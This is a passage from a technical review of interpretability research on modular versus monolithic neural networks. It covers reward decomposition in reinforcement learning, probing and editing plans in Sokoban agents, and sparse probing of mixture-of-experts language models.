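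To test whether the groups had different functions, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that won it most often. They then removed one group at a time and compared the loss in accuracy on its own classes with the loss on the rest. These are the average losses, in percentage points.

| Network and layer | Own classes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Competing groups, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 |
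| Ordinary network, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Competing groups, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary network, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 |

In the second layer, the gap between own and other classes was about 11 points for both networks. Competition made it much easier to see which group handled which images, but removing a group was no more selective than removing an arbitrary block of neurons from an ordinary network. In the third layer, the gap was 18 points with competition and 7 without, which is better evidence of specialised function. The comparison used only one trained network of each kind, so the difference between layers needs to be replicated.

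### Giving each module its own reward

The named modules for answering questions often did the wrong jobs because training corrected only the final answer. Giving each module its own reward avoids part of this problem. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, split the total reward into several parts and trained a module on each one. Module k learns an action value, Qₖ(s, a), which estimates how much of its own kind of reward will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum:

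Q(s, a) = Σₖ Qₖ(s, a).

Suppose the warehouse robot has one module for deliveries and another for keeping its battery charged.

| Action | Delivery module | Battery module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the shelf | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| Drive to the charger | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Wait | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot drives to the charger because, compared with driving to the shelf, this gains 9 points of expected battery reward and loses only 6 points of expected delivery reward. A single network would show only the total scores, 6 for the charger and 3 for the shelf, and not the trade-off behind them. The separate values also show that the robot would go to the shelf if the charger's advantage for the battery fell below 6 points. They don't show why the battery module predicts a reward of −5 at the shelf, because each module can still be a black box.

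The values can also be poor forecasts. In the basic version of the architecture, each module learns the value it would get if it controlled every later action. Suppose three parcels lie one step from the robot in different directions. Each parcel is worth 10 and has its own module, and a reward loses 10% of its value with every step of delay.

If the robot takes one parcel now, that parcel's module predicts 10. The others predict 8.1 each, because the robot would have to step back before reaching their parcels, so the sum is 26.2. If the robot waits, every module predicts 9, on the assumption that it will take control on the next step, and the sum is 27. The robot therefore waits, faces the same choice again, and never moves.

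The values correctly explain why the robot waited, but they predict rewards it will never receive. No module ranked waiting highest, so asking which module "won" would be misleading.

Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that adding the modules' values generally doesn't give the best policy. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier counterexample. One solution is to train every module with SARSA, using the action that the whole agent takes next. The modules' values then add up to the value of the policy the agent follows.

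A simpler alternative is to have each module predict the reward it would get if all later moves were random. The predictions are then not based on any module taking control. This worked best in a game where the agent had to collect five fruits from a grid with ten possible locations. With one module for each location, the agent did much better than one with the same network trained on the total reward.

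Designers can also add a reward for cooperation. Microsoft Research's *Decomposing tasks like humans* describes a pair of agents that learned the game Catch three times as fast as a single agent. One agent sees the whole screen and requests a paddle movement, while the other sees only part of the screen and controls the paddle. The second agent gets a large reward for catching the ball and a smaller one for following requests. Without the smaller reward, the paddle arrived too late, and with a reward of 2.0 it tended to overshoot. With a reward of 0.1, it caught every ball. The division of labour therefore depended on how the designers tuned the reward for following requests.

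### Do the separate values help people?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed people the separate values as bars. The 124 participants, who were not AI experts, watched an agent play a simple strategy game. The agent received six kinds of reward, including one for destroying an enemy fort and another for damaging a friendly one. Some participants saw the bars, some saw saliency maps (which highlight the inputs that most affect a value), some saw both, and some saw neither.

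Participants who saw the bars gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent made decisions (p = 0.012). Saliency maps had a weaker effect (p = 0.086). Of the four groups, only the one that saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. Better descriptions didn't clearly lead to better predictions. Participants' success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely between situations, and no group improved over time.

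The bars also revealed an error in the agent's values, which often predicted heavy penalties for harming friendly units even when the agent was attacking an enemy. The trained agent attacked friendly units only when it had no other choice. But during training it had sometimes acted at random, and SARSA had included the resulting penalties in its predictions. Eight of the 124 participants noticed the problem. All eight were among the roughly half who had seen the bars, so most people who could have noticed it didn't mention it.

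In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out the priorities of agents playing a driving game and Pacman. Bars that broke down an agent's expected reward by source helped in both studies. Summaries of the agent's most important moments helped in Pacman, though less than the bars did, and were most useful when an agent's preferences were close together.

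The size of a reward can be a poor guide to an agent's behaviour. In Pacman, ordinary pills had the smallest reward, but there were so many that an agent whose priorities had not been adjusted focused mainly on them. The bars could show this. However, Septon and colleagues had partly used the agents' action values to decide which answers were correct, which gave an advantage to people who saw those values.

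Reward bars also don't show what the agent expects to happen. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes an explanation that compares the outcome of the agent's action with that of an alternative action. Its two studies, with 115 and 49 participants, tested this explanation alone and combined with reward bars.

### One agent with several needs

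Separate rewards can affect how well an agent learns, as well as how easy it is to explain. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a modular agent with a monolithic one in a grid containing four resources, such as food and water, that each met a different bodily need. Each agent had to keep all four internal levels near a target of 5 while the levels fell steadily and the resources were in different places.

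The monolithic agent had one network and one measure of overall need:

D = √(Σᵢ |5 − hᵢ|⁴),

where hᵢ is the level of resource i in the body. Its reward at each step was the reduction in D. The modular agent had a separate network for each need, with a reward based only on that need, and it added the four networks' action values. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters, and every network received the same information.

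The monolithic agent did better when it began with a longer period of random exploration, while the modular agent did at least as well with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules explore for one another. For example, when the need for food determines where the agent goes, the water module also learns about places it wouldn't have chosen.

Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, which neither agent had seen before. The modular agent kept its other three levels close to their targets, but the monolithic agent's were badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover.

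Part of this difference probably comes from the reward formula. Suppose one of the other levels is 1 unit below its target and the rest are correct. Fixing it normally earns both agents a reward of 1. But once the fourth level is stuck 15 units above its target, the monolithic agent earns only

√(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002.

The modular agent still earns 1. This is an advantage of separate rewards, but it doesn't show that separate networks are more robust. A monolithic agent that received the sum of the four separate rewards would be a better comparison.

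A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in a wider range of environments. It also found that the modular agents coped better as the number of needs increased, and attributes this to their built-in exploration and more efficient internal representations. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* reports that agents with more specialised modules learned and generalised better on a navigation task. Because that comparison varied the architecture, it suggests that separate networks can help too.

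*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Dulberg and colleagues' modules as competing to select an action. The modules divide the agent's goals, but not necessarily its skills. The food and water modules, for example, must both learn, in separate networks, how movement changes the agent's surroundings. Separate rewards therefore make each module's goal clear, but not how the agent divides the work of achieving those goals.

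## What does probing a monolithic agent reveal about its subtasks?

An agent with one network and one reward has no separate modules or goals to inspect, so researchers have to look for any subtasks in its activations. Some of the most detailed work of this kind is on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets.

A Sokoban level in these studies has 8 × 8 playable squares, some of them walls, with four boxes and four targets. When the player walks into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction if the next square is free. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The game has two obvious subtasks: finding a route for each box and walking to the square from which to push it.

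The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its three layers all run three times before each move, and each repetition is called a tick. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The numbers at one square mostly affect neighbouring squares at the next update, and the same weights apply at every square.

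DRC agents are model-free, which means they aren't given a model of how the game works or a procedure for searching through possible moves. But they solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before playing, as if they used the time to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside one such agent, which solved 97.3% of new levels, to find out whether it was planning. They define planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating their consequences, and acting on the result.

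### Probing every square

The team had to guess what a plan would look like inside the network before training any probes. They expected it to consist of labels on individual squares, and chose two labels.

- **Agent moves:** the direction in which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never".
- **Box pushes:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".

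These labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could assign them only after each game had finished. The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers stored at one square. With five possible answers, such a probe has 160 weights, too few for it to compute a route itself.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate without finding any plan. The researchers therefore used macro F1, which gives all five labels equal weight. A probe that always answered "never" would score just under 0.2. The table compares probes on the agent's memory with baseline probes on the raw board.

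| What the probe reads | Agent moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| One square of layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square of layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 × 3 squares of layer 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is very weak, because its only input is what the square contains, such as a wall or a box. The 3 × 3 comparison is fairer, and the probes on the agent's memory still outperform the baseline by more than 0.4. This is much stronger evidence than the probes on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model gave, since some of those did no better than a constant guess. Adding the neighbouring squares also improves the baseline far more than it improves the probes on the agent's memory, so the network seems to store most of the plan for a square at that square.

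### What a wrong guess would have missed

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of its upcoming moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes to predict the agent's action between one and ten steps ahead. These probes read a whole layer and had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, but they only slightly outperformed probes trained on the raw board. A team that had tried only this format could easily have concluded that the agent had no plan.

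Smaller errors in choosing what to probe for would have mattered less. Probes for the direction in which the agent leaves a square, or in which a box arrives at one, performed somewhat worse than the chosen probes. Probes for whether the agent or a box would use a square, regardless of direction, performed slightly better, as expected, because this is easier to predict.

The method also assumes that the plan is local and that a linear probe can read it. Locality is a natural guess when a network's memory has the same layout as the board. Without that layout, one-square probes would make no sense, and researchers would have to search each layer as a whole.

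### Watching the plan form

The probes' predictions can be drawn as arrows on the board. The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with mistakes such as a missing arrow. Over successive ticks, the routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and several can grow at once.

The routes also change when they won't work. In one level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, which was the only target one of them could reach. Two ticks later, the arrows led the other box to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the arrows changed to go around it. Routes also formed in levels from which the researchers had removed the agent, though in some of these the routes later disappeared, and nobody has explained why.

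These examples were selected, so it is easy to read too much into them. An arrow that changes after an obstacle appears is consistent with the agent evaluating its plan, but a simpler rule could also produce the change. Averages are more informative. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved on average over the 15 extra ticks. They also found that, among versions of the agent from early in training, those with more readable plans gained more from waiting. This is weaker evidence, because almost everything about an agent improves early in training.

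### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these labels, the researchers wrote new ones into its memory. A probe has a direction w for each answer, and adding it to the memory g at one square makes that answer more likely:

g ← g + w.

The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for one box. Normally the agent takes the short route. They wrote "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also used random directions of similar size.

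| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions clearly work better than the random ones, but the random ones do surprisingly well in most columns. Results for the random directions vary widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points for the agent's path. These levels have only two sensible routes, so an edit that merely disrupts the short route could send the agent down the other.

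Another test avoids this problem. In these levels, one box and target sit side by side at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent immediately pushes the near box onto its target, it blocks the corridor. Without time to wait, the agent solved none of 200 such levels. Writing in an arrow for the agent to enter the corridor, or for the box to move aside, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. Simply disrupting a plan probably would not have this effect.

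### From probes to mechanism

Even a successful edit doesn't explain how the network builds the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of this process in another DRC agent with the same arrangement of layers and ticks. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and found that many store parts of the plan directly, so they can be read without a probe or a search for rotated subspaces. For example, a high value at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

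The last column shows how often they could make the agent take a different action by editing the channels.

| Channels | Number | What they store | Success of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where boxes will go | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will go | 53.2% |
| Combined paths | 29 | Paths in several directions | – |
| Next action, agent's square | 4 | The next move | 98.9% |
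| Next action, whole board | 4 | The next move | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets | – |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear | – |

In the same test, edits using probe directions succeeded 82.5% of the time for box movement and 20.7% for agent movement. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation, not a causal one, because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That criticism is reasonable for the agent probes but seems too strong for the box probes, whose success rate was less than 4 percentage points below that of the channels. The agent-movement channels probably score low because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was pushing one.

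The team also erased what the channels had stored from earlier and let the network recompute their values from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels (the box, agent and combined channels) reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share solved by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

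The network's kernels contain the rules for building a path. They are small grids of weights that calculate a square's new value from the old values around it. In a simplified corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, some kernels respond to the box and mark square 1 as "push right". Others respond to the target and mark square 5, where the last push has to start. A forward kernel then extends the path to square 2, while a backward kernel extends the other end to square 4. At the next update, the two ends meet on square 3.

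Other kernels let a path turn by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's. They have smaller weights, so paths tend to go straight until something stops them.

If a box could go down or right from a square, the channels for those two directions suppress each other there until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the weights between the channels, both routes stayed active.

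The agent prunes dead ends using negative values, which walls and other obstacles produce. The kernels that extend paths also carry these values back along a path that has run into a wall, erasing it square by square. A weaker alternative at an earlier junction can then replace it. In one large level, the researchers changed the negative values near a wall to positive ones, and the planned route went straight through the wall.

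They repeated this on cases from 512 levels in which a planned square suddenly lost more than half its value while a neighbouring square had a negative value. Making the neighbour's value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that store imminent moves. Negative values also have other uses in the imminent-move channels, such as choosing between directions, so the evidence that pruning explains the losses is good for distant moves and weaker for imminent ones.

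Knowing the mechanism allowed the team to fix a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where path values faded before the two ends could meet. In a series of zigzag levels, the network could solve boards up to 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 × 25, but larger multipliers could leave the plan stuck in a loop.

The agent's reward includes a small penalty for every step, which should favour short routes, but the path channels don't seem to record a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect first. When the researchers started it with two unfinished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from the target, it completed the longer one and dropped the shorter.

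### Which parts divide by subtask?

The network uses partly separate channels to plan box routes and agent movement, but the two subtasks are not independent. Once a box has a path, the network copies that path into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box to push it. The agent-movement channels also have their own kernels for finding a way to the box. Another set of channels extracts the next move from the resulting agent path.

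Bush and colleagues found further signs of a division between how the agent plans its own path and how it routes boxes. Leaving out the "never" labels on the short route made their edits much less effective for the agent's path but only somewhat less effective for the box's route. They suggest that the agent finds its own path mainly by avoiding squares, and routes boxes in a different way. In the corridor levels, editing the agent's path in layer 2 worked well, while editing the box's route in that layer did no better than a random edit. Editing the box's route worked better in layer 3.

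The same order appears in other networks. In a Sokoban agent with 24 ordinary convolutional blocks and no memory, box pushes became steadily more readable until about block 10, and agent moves until about block 16. In a DRC with nine layers and one tick, box pushes were readable in layers 6 to 8 and agent moves in layers 8 and 9. Edits to a box's route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, though the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. The later layer may hold a copy of a decision the network has already made. A DRC with a single layer and nine ticks represented both subtasks in that one layer, so the subtasks don't need separate layers.

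Much of the computation is shared. The 29 combined channels mix directions, every square uses the same kernels, and those kernels both extend and prune paths. None of the labelled groups is a module for a particular box.

When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network separates the pushes by time. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network stores the second push in a long-term channel until the first is over, then moves it to a short-term one. The agent sometimes leaves one box to work on another and then returns, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain what determines when it switches.

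The main ablation removed box and agent channels together, so the evidence falls short of a double dissociation. Removing them separately might not produce one either. The agent's path depends on the box's, so removing the box channels should damage both subtasks.

The general design seems to recur across training runs. In four more networks, an automatic method found 28 to 36 channels for planned movements and next actions, and all four had kernels that extend paths. Most also had the competition between directions. But these are all DRC networks, and other architectures might solve Sokoban differently.

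### Finding subgoals without naming them

The researchers who studied Sokoban had to decide which subtasks to look for. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tried to make the subtasks emerge without labels. They trained networks to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents that had to visit coloured squares in a set order. The recordings didn't include labels for where the agents were going. In one version the agent moved around a small grid, and in the other it was a simulated four-legged robot that controlled its eight joints.

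The networks still encoded some information about the goal. In the grid version there were four possible subgoals, each a pair of colours to visit in turn. The accuracy of linear probes for the current subgoal rose from about 30% in early layers to about 50% in the middle of the network. These figures are averages over whole recordings, and the probes became more confident as an agent's movements revealed its destination.

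The team then trained a controller for each subgoal, using the correct labels. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activations e in one layer:

e ← e + Ue.

Researchers could make the frozen network complete longer tasks with new combinations of subgoals by switching on these controllers in the right order. Controllers worked best in the middle of the network, whereas probes worked well from the middle to the end. As in the nine-layer Sokoban agent, researchers can read a subgoal in some layers where changing it has less effect.

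Finally, they removed the labels and added a second network, the metacontroller, to generate the controllers. At each step it proposes a new code z̃, and a switch β between 0 and 1 determines how much of the old code to replace:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁.

The old code stays in place when β is near 0 and gives way to the new one when β is near 1. Another part of the metacontroller turns z into the matrix U. Training rewards better predictions of the expert's actions and penalises the information in each proposal. A proposal that carries no information adds no penalty, so training favours sending a useful code once and keeping it until the behaviour changes.

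The switch learned to stay near 0 and jump to near 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. The researchers call the match essentially perfect and illustrate it with three recordings from each environment. The metacontroller was not given the number of subgoals or when they changed, but during training it had access to the whole recording, including later steps. Its timing therefore shows that the original network can be steered one subgoal at a time, but does not show that the network marks the boundaries by itself.

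A comparison suggests that the original network does contribute. When it was trained together with the metacontroller instead of being frozen first, the switch usually fired only once, at the start. With a frozen network, its firings matched the subgoals over a range of penalty strengths.

There is less evidence that each code stands for a particular subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that had been active when the robot reached a certain colour and inserted them in new situations. The robot then reached that colour 36% of the time, up from 23%. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, success rose from 10% to 24%. Inserting the codes works more often than chance would explain, but it usually fails.

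The codes were still very useful for learning. The team rewarded an agent only for completing a new sequence and let it choose a new code each time the switch fired. The agent learned to succeed at a high rate, while ordinary reinforcement learning on single actions still failed after a million attempts. A version that chose a new code at every step succeeded fairly often at first but didn't improve, which suggests that holding a code for several steps matters for learning as well as exploration.

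This method requires guessing the penalty and the layer to control instead of the subgoals. If the penalty is wrong, the switches may not match any subgoal. The tasks were also built from clearly separate subgoals, so it is unclear what the switch would do in Sokoban, where the agent can push one box partway, leave it, and return to it later.

### Hierarchy in language models

Language models also break problems into steps, and *H-Probes* looks for the structure of those steps in their activations. The main task is to find the shortest path between two nodes in a small tree whose nodes are numbered at random. One probe estimates a node's depth, which is its distance from the root. The other looks for a subspace in which the distance between two nodes' activations matches the number of links between them.

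Both probes worked on new examples like those in their training data. When both were trained on trees with one or two levels below the root, the distance probe also did well on trees with three or four, but the depth probe's correlation with the truth on those was only about 0.2 to 0.3. Testing only for depth might have suggested that the model barely represents larger trees.

The school mathematics problems had no tree to compare with, so the researchers used another language model to label which earlier steps each step depended on, and treated those labels as the true structure. In the larger reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters, the best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. The depth result may partly reflect position in the text, since later steps tend to depend on longer chains of earlier ones. If the labels were wrong, the probes could also miss a structure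 that was there.

The ablation results are mixed. On trees, deleting the probes' six directions reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the six directions in which activations varied most during the model's reasoning. On the mathematics problems, deleting the distance directions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 points on questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 2.7 points for random directions. For a chat model of the same size, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points, respectively.

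On a separate benchmark, the reasoning model had to find the common ancestor of two nodes. It originally got 33 of 82 questions right.

| | Probe directions deleted | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Still right (of 33) | 17 | 24 |
| Newly right (of 49) | 16 | 11 |
| Total right (of 82) | 33 | 35 |

Deleting the probe directions changed many answers but not the total number of correct ones. If the researchers had counted only the correct answers that the model lost, as they did for the mathematics problems, the result would have looked like clear evidence that the model needs those directions.

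The random directions are also a weak comparison. The probes could use only the ten directions in which the activations varied most, and deleting several of those would probably cause harm whatever they represent. Deleting random directions from among the same ten would better test whether the harm comes specifically from losing the hierarchy.

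## Are modular systems easier to interpret than comparable monolithic ones?

To test whether modules make a system easier to interpret, researchers need two systems with similar tasks, training and size, only one of which has modules. The closest pairs are language models. A dense model has one large feedforward network per layer, whose neurons all process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has experts in place of that network.

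Most of these comparisons concern single neurons. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one.

### Probing a few neurons at a time

An ordinary probe can combine thousands of neurons, so it can succeed even if no single neuron represents the concept. A k-sparse probe may use only k of them. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used such probes to look for more than 100 features in seven language models. A quick way to choose the neurons is to score each neuron j by

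aⱼ = |average activation with the concept − average activation without it|.

If a neuron's activation averages 2.1 on French text and 0.3 on other text, its score is the difference, 1.8. The k highest-scoring neurons are the inputs to a simple classifier, which is tested on recognising the concept in new examples. If a classifier using one neuron does nearly as well as one using 64, the concept is concentrated in that neuron.

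Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers often represent a phrase such as "social security" with a combination of polysemantic neurons, while middle layers have neurons that seem dedicated to broader features such as Python code. They also warn that how well a neuron scores as a detector of a concept depends heavily on the negative examples. When testing for "politician", a neuron for people in general will score well if the negative examples are random words, and a neuron for politics in general will score well if they are all names of people who aren't politicians. Even a perfect score can't rule out that the neuron also responds to something missing from the test, so they think firm claims of monosemanticity can't be justified.

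### Experts against dense layers

Before labelling whole experts, Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probes to compare six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones. They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX documents, 20 features of computer code, and 10 features of the text itself, such as capital letters. Each concept had 5,000 sample tokens, half positive. They trained the probes on three-quarters of the samples and tested them on the rest, with k ranging from 1 to 64.

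The researchers trained probes on every layer of the dense models and on every expert in every layer of the mixture-of-experts models, then reported the best result for each concept. Where possible, they paired models from the same family with similar numbers of active parameters (those used for each token).

With one neuron (k = 1), the experts often had near-optimal F1 scores, while the dense models scored much lower and varied more from concept to concept. The gap was largest at k = 1, and the experts scored higher in all four categories.

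The experts' advantage could come from having more parameters in total. To check this, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, with the dense OLMo-7B. OLMoE still scored clearly higher. Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, but still higher than its dense counterparts.

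Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic, but the probes for experts had two advantages that could have produced much of this result.

### Two advantages for the experts

Each expert's probe used only the tokens the router sent to that expert. This can make the task easier, because a neuron that responds to all mathematics would look like a superscript detector if its expert rarely received mathematics other than superscripts.

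Routing can also raise F1 directly. Suppose an expert receives 80% of a concept's 2,500 positive tokens and 5% of its 2,500 negative ones, which is 2,000 positives and 125 negatives. A probe that labeled every token positive would have an F1 of 0.97 on this sample, but 0.67 on the balanced samples that the dense models received. The difference would come entirely from how the router sorted the tokens, whether or not the expert's neurons represented the concept.

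The other advantage is the number of attempts. For each concept and each k, the reported score is the best of this many probes.

| Model | Experts used per token | Probes to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 256 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 |

A high score by luck is more likely when there are more probes and each is tested on fewer tokens. If Qwen3's router spread the 5,000 tokens evenly, each expert would receive about 312, with 78 of those used for testing. If every probe were really 80% accurate and their errors were independent, the best of 6,144 probes would typically score about 95%. The best of 36 probes on a dense model, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 82%. Real probes differ in quality, so the true distortion is probably smaller. But the number of probes rises as routing gets sparser in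 these models, so luck could also contribute to that trend.

Comparing OLMoE with OLMo-7B doesn't remove either advantage. The two models have similar numbers of parameters, but OLMoE has about 1.05 million expert neurons, while OLMo-7B has about 352,000 neurons in the corresponding layers.

Several controls could separate these effects from cleaner neurons.

- **The same tokens for both models.** Researchers could train each dense probe on only the tokens that one expert received. If the dense scores rose to match, easier samples would explain the gap.
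- **All tokens for the experts.** An expert's neurons could count as zero whenever the router doesn't choose it. This would test whether a neuron, together with its router, picks out the concept in ordinary text.
- **Separate data for choosing the winner.** Researchers could pick the best expert on one set of examples and report its score on another. They could also cut dense layers into blocks the size of an expert, so that both models have similar numbers of candidates.
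- **Shuffled labels.** Repeating the whole search with meaningless labels would show how high a score luck can produce.

Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, and they choose the best expert in order to measure the most a model can do. They don't report any of these four controls.

### Later checks

Later work has run related checks without repeating the comparison. Zhou and colleagues found that two samples of the same kind of text shared many important neurons, but this could have been because both samples went to the same experts. They therefore calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, chosen at random. The real overlap was higher by an average of 22 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model, so particular neurons inside experts seem to specialise beyond what the router explains. The test included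 no dense models, so it doesn't show that experts specialise more than dense layers.

A neuron that looks monosemantic may respond to a word's spelling rather than its meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 that detect a particular word don't distinguish between its senses. Many of the 58 concepts, such as digits and capital letters, are visible in the token itself. Because this problem affects both experts and dense layers, it weakens the comparison between them less than it weakens the claim that the neurons represent concepts.

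Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) matched their models more closely in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained a small mixture-of-experts model and a small dense model on the same billion tokens, with equal active parameters, then fitted one dictionary of features to a layer of both. The dictionary contained 910 features specific to the mixture, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones. They interpret this to mean that the mixture has fewer, more specialised features. But the mixture's own features were active more often than the shared ones, which is odd for specialised features, and they did not check what any of them meant.

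### Why routing might reduce superposition

The theoretical case for cleaner experts comes from toy models. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) uses small reconstruction networks like those that Braun and colleagues decomposed, with inputs in which most features are zero. In a mixture, each expert compresses and reconstructs the features with its own, smaller set of hidden dimensions.

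When only one expert runs, features in different experts can't interfere with one another, so there is less to gain from packing them tightly. To measure the packing, Chaudhari and colleagues summed the squares of the weights and divided by the number of dimensions. A score above 1 means superposition. A fully represented feature adds about 1 to the sum, so 40 such features in 20 dimensions would score 2.

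One study compared a dense network with 100 features and 20 dimensions to mixtures that divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The mixtures had less superposition, and the superposition score fell as the number of experts rose.

Part of this may come from the formula for mixtures:

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ‖Wᵉ‖² / m.

Here k is the number of active experts, and m is the number of dimensions in each. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that expert e is used and as its average routing weight. The probabilities add up to k and the weights to 1. If the calculation used the weights, dividing by k would make the larger mixtures look cleaner than they were, since they had 2 and 5 active experts. The four-expert mixture had only one active expert, so its advantage over the dense network doesn't depend on which definition was used.

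The mixtures also reconstructed their inputs less accurately at every level of sparsity, though the gap shrank with more experts. Superposition let the dense network store more features, so the mixtures were cleaner partly because they represented fewer. They also used only 4 or 5 of their 20 dimensions on each input.

In a separate test of 1,000 experts with ordinary starting weights, 461 had no feature free of superposition. Among experts with exactly one such feature, average use rose from 9.6% to 67% when only that feature was active, so the router tended to send features to the experts that represented them without superposition.

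Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition, even if a feature's direction combines several neurons. A single-neuron probe could still fail on such a feature. The toy models therefore make the results of Herbst and colleagues more plausible, but don't predict them directly.

### Experts designed to be readable

Some developers redesign experts to make them easier to interpret. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoE-X, whose experts use ReLU so that most of their neurons output exactly zero. Its router estimates how many neurons each expert would activate and favours the experts with the fewest.

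The test compared models with equal numbers of active parameters that read chess games as text. It used chess because the board position gives a known answer to check the neurons against. Coverage is the F1 score of the best neuron for detecting each board property, averaged over all the properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Loss (lower is better) |
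|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| Monet, an earlier interpretable design | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |

This comparison includes one of the missing controls, since neurons in unselected experts count as zero. Ordinary experts still beat the dense model, but they offered 16,384 neurons to choose from, compared with the dense model's 4,096. In a preliminary test by the same team, widening a dense network to 8,192 neurons raised its coverage to 0.53, higher than any mixture in the table, though the training settings may have differed. Width could therefore explain much of the advantage in coverage.

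MoE-X improves on ordinary experts almost entirely in reconstruction, and most of that gain comes from ReLU. With ReLU and an ordinary router, reconstruction was already 0.829. Monet scored below the plain dense model, so designing an architecture for interpretability doesn't necessarily make it more interpretable.

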